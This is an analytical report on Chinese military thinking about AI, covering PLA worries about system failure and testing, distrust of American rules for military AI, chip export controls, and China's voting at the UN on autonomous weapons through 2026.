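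AI can also fail without enemy interference. PLA researchers write about hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that sound confident. News articles warn of "information cocoons", in which an officer who sees only what the software selects may miss intelligence that does not fit the software's patterns. Others point out that machines make mistakes no human would, and that people may overlook these mistakes because they are hard to imagine.

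The evidence that Chinese military writers worry about AI failure is strong because it comes from separate research teams and two periods, and much of it is technically specific. We know less about how common each worry is, because Bresnick mostly writes "some" or "several" and gives few counts. Wang and colleagues could often read only abstracts, and authors tend to put their results there and their doubts later in the paper.

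### Can commanders use the machines?

PLA writers discuss the dangers of commanders trusting machines too little or too much. A commander might ignore a correct warning, wasting the money the PLA spent on the machine, or trust a wrong one and approve a strike on the wrong ship. The writers usually recommend better education to address both dangers.

Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility, so its users must ask the right questions, know its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. Bu Qigeng made a similar point in "Let New Equipment Become New-Quality Combat Power", published in *PLA Daily* on 18 June 2025, writing that however good the violin, "what really matters is the skill of the player". Wang and colleagues also found proposals for a standard set of AI courses, a library of case studies on working with machines, and software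 that presents options differently depending on how uncertain they are.

The last proposal would do the most for safety. If a system displays 60% confidence in a target, an officer knows that he should look again, which he wouldn't know from only a red box around a ship.

The PLA has more to do on education than some other forces. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may turn to advanced AI to compensate for these weaknesses. But an officer who needs software because he struggles to judge a situation is also unlikely to notice when its output is wrong.

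### Escalation and nuclear weapons

The results do differ on escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought AI and related technologies could make pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely and escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues, reading texts from 2024 and 2025, found little about escalation or about AI acting outside human control. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these topics, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilians.

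Some evidence suggests that civilians do this work. Wang and colleagues note that experts outside the military have discussed such risks, and point to a safety framework that China's internet regulator published in September 2025. They also relied heavily on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, which are unlikely to publish essays on how wars begin. Secrecy may also be part of the explanation, but the subject was open to discussion in July 2021, when *PLA Daily* published an article entitled "Artificial Intelligence: A Key Variable for Global Strategic Stability". The change could therefore reflect who was writing and where, and does not show that the PLA has stopped worrying.

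When PLA writers do discuss escalation, they often attribute the danger to other countries' weapons. For example, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. This warning gives the PLA no reason to limit its own systems.

Yuan's brief covers Chinese analysts' views on AI and nuclear weapons. China relies on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it has to keep some missiles hidden or moving. Chinese analysts fear that American AI will combine satellite images and other intelligence to find those missiles, which the United States could then destroy with accurate conventional weapons. A Chinese leader who believed this might feel pressure to launch early. The same analysts see risks in using AI in nuclear command and control, including errors nobody can explain,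 corrupted data and too little time to decide. According to Yuan, they have relatively little trust in AI for this purpose and stress human intervention.

That finding matters for cooperation, but there is little evidence for it. Yuan's footnote cites two articles, neither from a military publication. One appeared in *Theory and Practice of Science and Technology* in December 2024, and the other in *People's Tribune*, a magazine in the *People's Daily* group, in February 2025. Yuan also reports that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear stability will hold, because states will hide and harden their forces, and that little public information exists about what China is doing with AI in its nuclear command. This evidence shows that Chinese specialists advise caution here, but not that the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, follows their advice.

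### The Party's command of the armed forces

The Communist Party has insisted since Mao's time that it commands the military. Weapons that select their own targets are a problem for that rule, because neither the Party nor the operator controls a weapon that acts without orders. Authors in Bresnick's sample discuss this problem in technical terms, as one of "controllability". Some doubt that humans can fully control AI systems, and some would restrict military AI for this reason.

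AI decision software could also weaken the PLA leadership's control by letting junior officers act quickly on their own judgement, or help the leadership supervise more closely by sending every unit's data to headquarters. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may stop it from getting the full benefit of this software.

Wang and colleagues found no PLA article specifically about making AI politically reliable, even though other parts of the Chinese government penalise AI output that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume any system it uses is politically sound. Another possibility is that political officers handle the subject, in which case engineering journals would be the wrong place to look.

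The Party's wish to keep command does not guarantee careful testing, because a drone can obey every order and still mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat.

### Do they want better testing?

Chinese specialists have been fairly open about the state of testing. The writers Bresnick read generally agree that soldiers won't trust intelligent systems without testing, and some complain that testing is expensive and can be dangerous, and that China lacks standards for it. Some also say that an autonomous weapon cannot be tested in every situation it might face. Testing every combination of ten conditions, such as weather, jamming and the number of civilian ships nearby, with five settings for each, would take almost ten million tests.

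Several authors want the PLA to test each component and then test the components together. Suppose a strike depends on five components, such as a sensor, a data link and a missile, and each works 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five work only 77% of the time, so the strike would fail almost one time in four even if every supplier truthfully reported a good result.

Their other proposals include standard datasets for evaluating AI-guided missiles, dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, rules for simulating weapons and algorithms, and testing standards for drone swarms and for teams of people and machines. Shared standards would let the PLA compare results. Two institutes' success rates aren't comparable if one counts a hit whenever a drone finds the right vehicle and the other counts it only when the drone does so within ten seconds.

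This is decent evidence that specialists want better testing in China, with two cautions. First, Bresnick treated an author's recommendations as a sign of what the PLA lacks, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is sensible, but an engineer may also call for a new test centre because they hope to run it. Second, the articles are from 2020 to 2022, when testing of military AI had only recently become a topic in China.

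There is less evidence from later years. Wang and colleagues report that scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute developed a framework in 2024 for assessing how vulnerable the PLA's AI systems are. They also cite a 2025 article on a platform for combining test data from different kinds of equipment. The quality control system in the November 2025 white paper would address some of the old complaints if the PLA built it. Experts in Bresnick's articles said that standardisation of intelligent weapons was still at an early stage and that China was developing unmanned boats and submarines without robust standards. China does not publish all its military standards, so the PLA may have filled some of these gaps since then without outsiders knowing.

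### What the PLA buys

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposal, in which PLA units describe what they want to buy and invite suppliers to respond. The requests were published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to support decisions, from strategy down to the choice of targets, and for tools to improve sensors and combine their data. The researchers conclude that the PLA wants faster decisions and more precise operations.

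The purchases therefore match the doctrine, and they show that the PLA was seeking capability while its specialists were complaining about reliability. They do not show how much the PLA spends on each. A contract for targeting software may include months of trials, and the PLA can test equipment at its own sites without publishing a request. Combining data from several sensors can also improve both capability and reliability, because a target that appears on radar and on camera is less likely to be a mistake. Comparing spending on the two would require the contracts and test budgets as well as the requests.

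Outsiders also know little about what the PLA has put into service. Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop or coordinate groups of machines, but no concrete applications. There was more reporting on logistics, education and simulated training, where a failure is less likely to start a war. In June 2025 the PLA announced a new engineering university for its Information Support Force, with ten majors including big data and intelligent vision. The university is an existing college that was upgraded and renamed, which shows that technical education has gained status but not necessarily that the PLA is spending more on it.

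The PLA is still under pressure to adopt AI faster. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a commentary in *PLA Daily* urged it to speed up adoption and said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point", as Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The commentary was telling Chinese soldiers what to learn from the war. China's defence ministry, speaking to foreigners, had criticised the American use of AI in the same war on ethical grounds.

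### Do they want to work on it with Americans?

PLA writers pay close attention to the United States. Of the 140 articles in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, 90 mention it, and it appears more often than all other countries combined. The writers measure China's progress against it and treat it as a model to copy. Most of the experts in Bresnick's sample thought the Americans were ahead, and several used public reports to describe American tests of AI systems.

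The Pentagon publishes enough about its tests and difficulties for Chinese engineers to learn from it without cooperating. An exchange would give them more detail, but they would have to share information about Chinese systems in return.

All four studies recommend cooperation or talks, but these recommendations are the researchers' own ideas rather than evidence of Chinese views. Bresnick proposes that the two countries discuss testing standards, AI in nuclear command and confidence-building measures. Wang and colleagues suggest official or unofficial talks on the risks that PLA authors neglect. The Lancaster study argues that Chinese admiration for American practice gives Washington a chance to spread safer habits, and Yuan wants Washington to engage Beijing on nuclear command. In the studies' findings on failure and testing, no PLA author asks for joint tests or an exchange of test methods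 with the United States. Yuan sees some interest on both sides in discussing AI and limiting its role in nuclear command, but cites an American article for this.

This lack of proposals for cooperation is weak evidence of unwillingness. An engineer writing about target recognition has no reason to propose diplomacy, and a PLA officer may not be free to. None of the four studies set out to measure support for cooperation. Scholars have made such proposals in unofficial talks with Americans, which are a more natural place for them.

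Chinese military writers who worry about AI failure also fear that an enemy will poison their data, deceive their sensors and exploit weaknesses in their software. Their worry about failure therefore does not necessarily lead to cooperation. As PLA engineers find more faults, they may have more to discuss with Americans but may also want to hide more.

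## Why do many in China distrust American rules for military AI?

Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that Washington writes rules for military AI to keep China behind and make it look reckless. American officials told reporters they wanted to highlight a contrast with China, which is good evidence that they used their main text, the Political Declaration of 2023, to cast China in a bad light. But there is little evidence that the declaration would slow down the PLA. It is not binding, and its provisions are much the same as those in China's own papers.

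### The argument

The suspicion is easiest to assess as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States leads in military AI.
2. It restricts China's access to the chips that China needs to catch up.
3. It drafts rules with its allies first and invites other countries later.
4. Such rules will therefore fix the American lead and cast China as irresponsible.

Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) made most of this argument in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report on trends in governing AI for Tsinghua's CISS. They credited the United States with leading technology, long management experience and more use of AI in real operations. They also accused America and Europe of using "soft rules", meaning non-binding principles, to build their own advantage, and of forming anti-China "small circles". One of their examples is the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, issued in 2019.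 A White House official welcomed these as the shared principles of like-minded democracies, and the G20 then adopted them. But Zhu and Su note that China takes part in the G20 version, so the principles did not remain limited to American allies. Zhu was an outside expert for CISS and Su an engineering undergraduate, so their report illustrates the argument but doesn't establish the government's view.

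For the second premise, Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, lists American investment screening, tighter export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese firms. Xiao Qian, also writing for CISS, writes that China sees these measures as attempts to contain its AI and preserve American hegemony.

In February 2026, *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang explained why China had declined to join the A Coruña summit's declaration on military AI. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he wrote that China thinks the existing framework could entrench Western technological hegemony and reduce the security of developing countries.

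### How China reacted to the Political Declaration

American officials briefed reporters before launching the declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023. They wanted to highlight a "contrast" with "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China", according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). A senior defence official added that neither country had said publicly how it makes sure its military AI works safely.

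Five weeks later Zhu and Su quoted the official's remark and called it an attempt to stigmatise China along ideological lines. They argued that the American military writes policies sooner than any other, including those of its allies, because it has more experience. American officials, they said, deliberately ignore this when they accuse China of secrecy. Zhu and Su did not dispute that China had published no procedures. They quoted no clause of the declaration, so their complaint is about how Washington presented it.

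The Chinese government said less. Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* reported that 45 countries had joined the American declaration by 13 November 2023, but China had not. On 30 November a journalist asked the defence ministry's spokesperson, Wu Qian, about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit military AI. In his answer, reported in PLA Daily's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), Wu promoted Xi Jinping's own initiative on AI governance, opposed using a lead in AI to endanger other countries' sovereignty, and said that China was willing to work with all parties on norms. He did not mention the American declaration.

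Analysts gave Wang a simpler explanation, that China would rather discuss military AI than limit its own options. A country could stay out for that reason even if it trusted Washington completely. Wu's answer fits both explanations.

### Four separate worries

Chinese authors often run several objections together, though each would need a different remedy.

**Rules could preserve a gap in capability.** Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department told the A Coruña summit that countries should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage. Zhu and Su noticed that the talks in The Hague had moved from restricting equipment to judging behaviour, and suggested that the strongest countries may want to secure their lead before they accept limits on equipment. Even a rule that treats both sides alike can favour the leader. Suppose the United States had ten autonomous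 systems in service and China had four, and that each year America added one and China three. China would catch up in three years, or in five if a rule made both countries spend two years on trials before they fielded any more. But Beijing can hardly object to all rules on behaviour, because the ban on autonomous weapons it proposed in 2018 would also cover only their use.

**Openness about testing could expose weaknesses to the stronger side.** Chinese authors tend to put this mildly. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, says that strategic weapons are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and Jin mentions defence secrets. If, for example, both navies revealed that their recognition software fails in heavy rain, the navy with more ships and better sensors could make more use of the information. The Pentagon is also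 already fairly open about its tests, so an exchange would probably reveal more new information about China than about the United States, though an American could reply that China has so far given nothing back.

**"Responsible" could become a label for excluding rivals.** Jin complained that the term is vague and that Washington poses as a responsible user of AI to put pressure on its competitors. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026) responded to Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had called America the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". Mast was discussing export controls, not weapons. The officials' briefing to Defense One is better evidence for this worry, because they were launching a text on responsible military AI and named China as the contrast.

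**Washington might not keep its own rules.** China's defence ministry has criticised the American use of AI in the operations against Venezuela and Iran. Liu Chong (2026), in *Courage for justice, action for solutions*, also criticised the Pentagon for speeding up its move to an "AI-prioritized" posture and signing agreements with eight technology companies. In English, the ministry's spokesperson Jiang Bin objected to letting AI "affect" war decisions, but in the Chinese text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, he objected only to AI that affects them "excessively" (过度). The PLA could keep its own decision software under that narrower standard.

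### What would the declaration cost China?

The declaration creates no legal duties. It also preserves each state's right to defend itself and to develop and use military AI, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. A summary on the website of Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, lists some of the declaration's ten measures. Militaries should give their AI well-defined uses, be able to audit it, and test it throughout its life. Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended behaviour, and senior officials should review the uses with the gravest consequences.

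China could accept most of the declaration without changing its policy. In its 2021 position paper, China asked for reliable systems, better assessment, trained operators and the ability to suspend a weapon. The February 2023 version of the declaration had a similar provision that militaries should be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Senior review should also suit the PLA, whose command is already very centralised.

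Audits and testing would probably burden China more than the United States, because the Americans based the declaration on existing Pentagon guidelines. Washington could endorse it by describing what it already does. The PLA may have equivalent rules, but it has not published them, and an endorsement would invite other countries to ask for them. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official who launched the declaration, told Defense One that one of its aims was to increase transparency. The declaration does not provide for inspectors, so Beijing could still decide how much to disclose. Compared with the United States, China would therefore lose some secrecy and prestige, but not weapons.

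The February version also included a provision for states to keep humans involved in any use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse that version, but Xi agreed to a similar principle with Biden in November 2024. This suggests China objects more to who writes a text, and how, than to its content.

Some American critics thought the declaration too weak. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) called it a positive signal but an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. A declaration that arms control advocates consider too weak is unlikely to freeze China's capabilities.

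### The American answer to "exclusive groupings"

Beijing's complaint about exclusive groupings concerns both membership and drafting. American officials have a good answer on membership. The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* quotes Jenkins as saying "We invite all states to join us", and a State Department official told Defense One that he wanted support from Asia and Latin America as well as NATO. The signatories include Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that there were 54 endorsers by March 2024 and that people from 60 countries attended their first plenary meeting, so some must have come from countries that had not endorsed the text. Bahrain was to chair one of the working groups.

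The officials have a weaker answer on drafting. China could join only by endorsing a text that Washington had written and revised without it. *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), from the American think tank CNAS, also recommended that the United States start by working with its closest allies to turn its "unilateral statement" into a multilateral one. Starting with allies is ordinary diplomacy, and China discusses military AI with Russia, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*. But Chinese writers are correct that allies came first.

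Pentagon officials have also directed the complaint back at China. *What the Pentagon Thinks About Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article in the department's voice, says that the United States has had a policy on responsible autonomy since 2012 and that China should now make the same commitments. This answers the fear that Washington has no rules of its own, but it will not reassure anyone who resents seeing China measured against an American list of commitments.

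The complaint has since spread beyond the military field. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington planned to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact, and that some EU governments objected to its vague definitions.

### Do the chip controls support the Chinese reading?

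The US government has been open about the military purpose of its chip controls. It argues that the processors that run commercial AI could also strengthen China's armed forces and intelligence services, as Barik explains in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*. Chinese officials can therefore conclude from its public statements alone that the United States wants to stay ahead.

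But the controls did not tighten steadily. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips and strengthen other chip controls, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. That November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the controls, suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. In January 2026 the bureau began to judge licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, justified the change in the bureau's announcement by saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

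American policy then changed direction. By the end of May 2026 the bureau had issued guidance that the licence requirements also cover overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms, and it told Quartz (2026) that these requirements dated from 2023. In June the Commerce Department extended export controls to some advanced AI models and allowed their release to trusted partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not one. In October China's commerce ministry protested against American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

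The largest step came on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use American chips without importing any. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

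Beijing treated the rule as a breach of trust. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion that went against the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said which understanding the rule had broken, so outsiders can't check the charge.

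The timing of the US rule curbing China's access to AI chips may have more to do with American politics than with strategy. Rush Doshi, a former China director on Biden's National Security Council, said on X that a controversy around Nvidia's former chief executive had driven the rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University called the rule "technological containment", but he also blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments.

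On the whole, the record supports the second premise, that Washington restricts chips to keep its lead. It doesn't show that Washington writes safety rules for the same purpose. A government could want to limit its rival's chips and also to prevent the rival's drones from starting a war by accident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this distinction after Shenzhen, saying that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". But suspicious listeners in Beijing would also remember his statement that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

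The controls have clearly damaged trust but have not ended contact. Xi met Trump three days after the new rule and talked about AI.

### When Washington declines rules too

The United States did not endorse the A Coruña declaration, which casts doubt on the idea that international rules would protect the American lead. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed it, and China also refused. Jin says the United States refused because rules could erode its lead, while China refused because they could entrench the West's. It is hard to see how one text could do both. He also suggests that Washington prefers rules made within its own alliances, but American allies have hosted every summit in this series.

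In September 2026 the United States also announced a command for autonomous warfare. The Political Declaration leaves states free to develop and use military AI, so creating the command does not violate it. But the announcement and the Pentagon's demand that companies let it use their AI without restrictions both make it harder to believe that American leaders expect rules to restrain their own forces.

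These events weaken the claim that Washington is using international rules to contain China, but add to the fear that it would not follow them. A rule could still hurt China if the PLA obeyed it and the Americans did not. Jin writes that each country fears the other will "free-ride" on its restraint. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to cheat.

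### Suspicion on both sides

Americans have similar complaints about China. Liang and Hu report that by July 2026 Bessent had called China's overtaking the United States in AI the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses. An article on the American national security site War on the Rocks accepts that Beijing shares some American goals, such as keeping AI away from bioterrorists. But it argues that other parts of Chinese AI governance serve the Communist Party, and notes that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989. It predicts that China will spread its approach partly by setting standards in international bodies; Zhu and Su say much the same of America. However, censorship in civilian chatbots is weak evidence of whether China would tell the truth about a failed weapons test.

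Xiao thinks both countries are caught in a security dilemma, in which each one's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. In her view, American controls can look like containment even if the United States doesn't intend to contain China. She wants both governments to define the areas that are too sensitive for cooperation, stop expanding them, and exchange safety principles and best practices in other areas.

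Sun is more cautious about military matters. He wants the two countries to deepen the principles they already share rather than rush into military dialogues or technical cooperation. In China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, he said that the Trump administration's security strategy does not present the rivalry as an all-out ideological struggle, and that Chinese policy circles had noticed the change. That should ease the worry about labels, at least as far as the White House is concerned.

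Xiao and Sun both write for CISS, which holds regular talks with Americans, so they are probably more open to cooperation than most. But harsher critics can support it too. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of American military AI and strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) accuse Washington of putting AI into its weapons to preserve its hegemony. Their abstract calls for China to build up its own military AI in response, and also for the two countries to look for more ways to cooperate on military AI.

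## Why does China want military AI handled at the United Nations?

Chinese writers complain that Washington wrote the Political Declaration with its allies and invited everyone else later. At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats can object to a text while it is still a draft. In April 2026 Shen Jian, then China's disarmament ambassador, said at the University of Geneva that the UN should keep its leading role on military AI, and that states should build a fair framework through full consultation and consensus. People's Daily Online reported his remarks in *中国の軍縮大使「グローバル安全保障イニシアティブ主導でAIの軍事利用に関するグローバル・ガバナンスを推進」* (2026).

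Of the UN's two main venues for military AI, only one works by consensus, which gives every member a veto. China's votes on autonomous weapons suggest that it prefers this venue, mainly because nobody there can write binding rules without its consent. Its wish to lead developing countries helps explain why it abstains instead of voting no.

### The expert group and the General Assembly

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The members do most of their work on autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, whose participants speak for their governments. The group drafts texts, and the members' conferences decide what to do with them. It deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, so most software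 that advises commanders is outside its mandate.

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts in the autumn, and the whole Assembly usually votes on them in December. A state that loses the vote can't stop the resolution but has no legal duty to follow it. The Assembly first took up military AI in 2024. Until then, states had discussed the subject in smaller groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office.

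In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons and five voted against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Any one of those three could have blocked the same proposal in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

The Assembly can also help states write a treaty that some military powers oppose. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, so its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a vote a few days later. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Campaigners have wanted to move the talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW in a similar way since its 2021 review conference, which only sent the subject back to the experts. One campaigner called the conference a dead end and suggested that willing states go ahead on their own, as they had done with landmines,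 according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. A government that feared such a treaty would want to keep the talks in the CCW.

### The voting record

The table covers the resolutions on autonomous weapons (2023 to 2026), military AI (2024 and 2025), and AI in nuclear command and control (2025). Each result lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

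| Subject | Year | Who voted | Result | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | Assembly | 152–4–11 | Abstained | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | Assembly | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | Assembly | 164–6–7 | Total only | Total only | Total only |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026 | First Committee | 163–5–9 | Abstained | No | No |
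| Military AI | 2024 | First Committee | 165–2–6 | Almost certainly yes | Yes | No |
| Military AI | 2025 | Assembly | 167–5–5 | Almost certainly yes | No | No |
| Nuclear command and control | 2025 | Assembly | 118–9–44 | Did not vote no | No | No |

The first two rows come from the official records of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and its successor of the same title (2024). The catalogue entry for the 2025 document of that title gives a total without listing countries. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports the October 2026 vote.

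China's votes on military AI are inferred here from records of which countries opposed or abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names every country that opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained, and China is not among them. Only 16 of the 193 members did not vote, so China very probably voted yes. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted no in the committee, and China is not on the list of abstentions in the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

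China abstained in votes on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, when the United States voted yes, and again in 2026, when the United States voted no. China now looks more accommodating than the United States, but only because Washington changed its vote. The United States also switched from yes to no on military AI between 2024 and 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation said the later text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology.

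The early resolutions asked for very little. In 2023 the Assembly expressed concern about an arms race and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write a report. China still abstained. Russia voted against the resolution in committee, complaining that it would undermine the CCW's expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. China may have had a milder form of the same objection.

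The military AI resolutions, which China appears to have supported, also required little of states. In the 2025 resolution, states agreed to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, but did not agree to restrict any weapon.

The resolution on nuclear command and control was stronger. Its supporters demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. China, the fifth recognised nuclear-weapon state, did not, but it may have abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* says that nuclear-armed states opposed the text or abstained, but does not mention China by name.

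A government could vote against this text and still oppose letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The United States had agreed with China a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use them.

### The review conference of 2026

The expert group's mandate was due to end in 2026, just before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), so the members had to decide what would come next. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later the group, chaired by the Netherlands, reached consensus on a text among all 128 members, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that the text defined lethal autonomous weapons and that the group had not yet published it. China is a member, so it must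 at least have decided not to block the text.

Governments disagreed widely when the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted binding rules within a year. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. On the first day, Russia delayed the agenda by objecting to letting the European Union and civil society groups observe the debate.

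The members reached a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The group could recommend a binding protocol. The compromise is weaker than the mandate UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted, but its timeline is much faster than that of the American proposal.

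Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed a commitment to one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Neither that article nor the reports by CNA and Anews mention China. Because the compromise required consensus, we can infer that China did not block it, but we cannot tell whether China had argued for something stronger or weaker.

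Because decisions require consensus, China loses little by staying silent. If it opposes a binding protocol that Russia is sure to block, it can say nothing and let Russia take the blame. If it supports the protocol, it can say so without having to follow it. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the news agency AFP that China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". This ambiguity would be tested in the next two years only if Russia and the United States stopped objecting, because China's position would then help decide the outcome.

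### A programme for the developing world

China's efforts at the UN are part of a wider, mostly civilian programme on AI. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for participants in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the initiative, China says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies, wants developing countries to have a greater voice, and supports UN discussions about an international body to govern AI. On military AI, it asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible.

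Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its possible headquarters. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with developing countries. The proposal was mainly about access to AI and common rules for it, so we can infer little from it about how China would handle weapons. A headquarters in Shanghai would give China more prominence than it has in a UN committee.

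This programme appeals to governments with few chips and no autonomous weapons. A health ministry that wants software to read X-rays benefits much more from cheap Chinese models and a promise that nobody will cut off its supply than from a rule about testing drone swarms.

China brought the same message to the First Committee in 2026, in a resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful use of technology. The committee approved it on 31 October, Beijing time. According to the Chinese news outlet Yicai, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the resolution would strengthen the UN's role and protect developing countries' right to use technology peacefully. The resolution also urges states to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations. Mao did not name the United States, but China makes much the same complaint about American chip controls. China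 had submitted such a resolution four times since 2021, and Mao called implementing it a priority of the Global Security Initiative, another of Xi's programmes.

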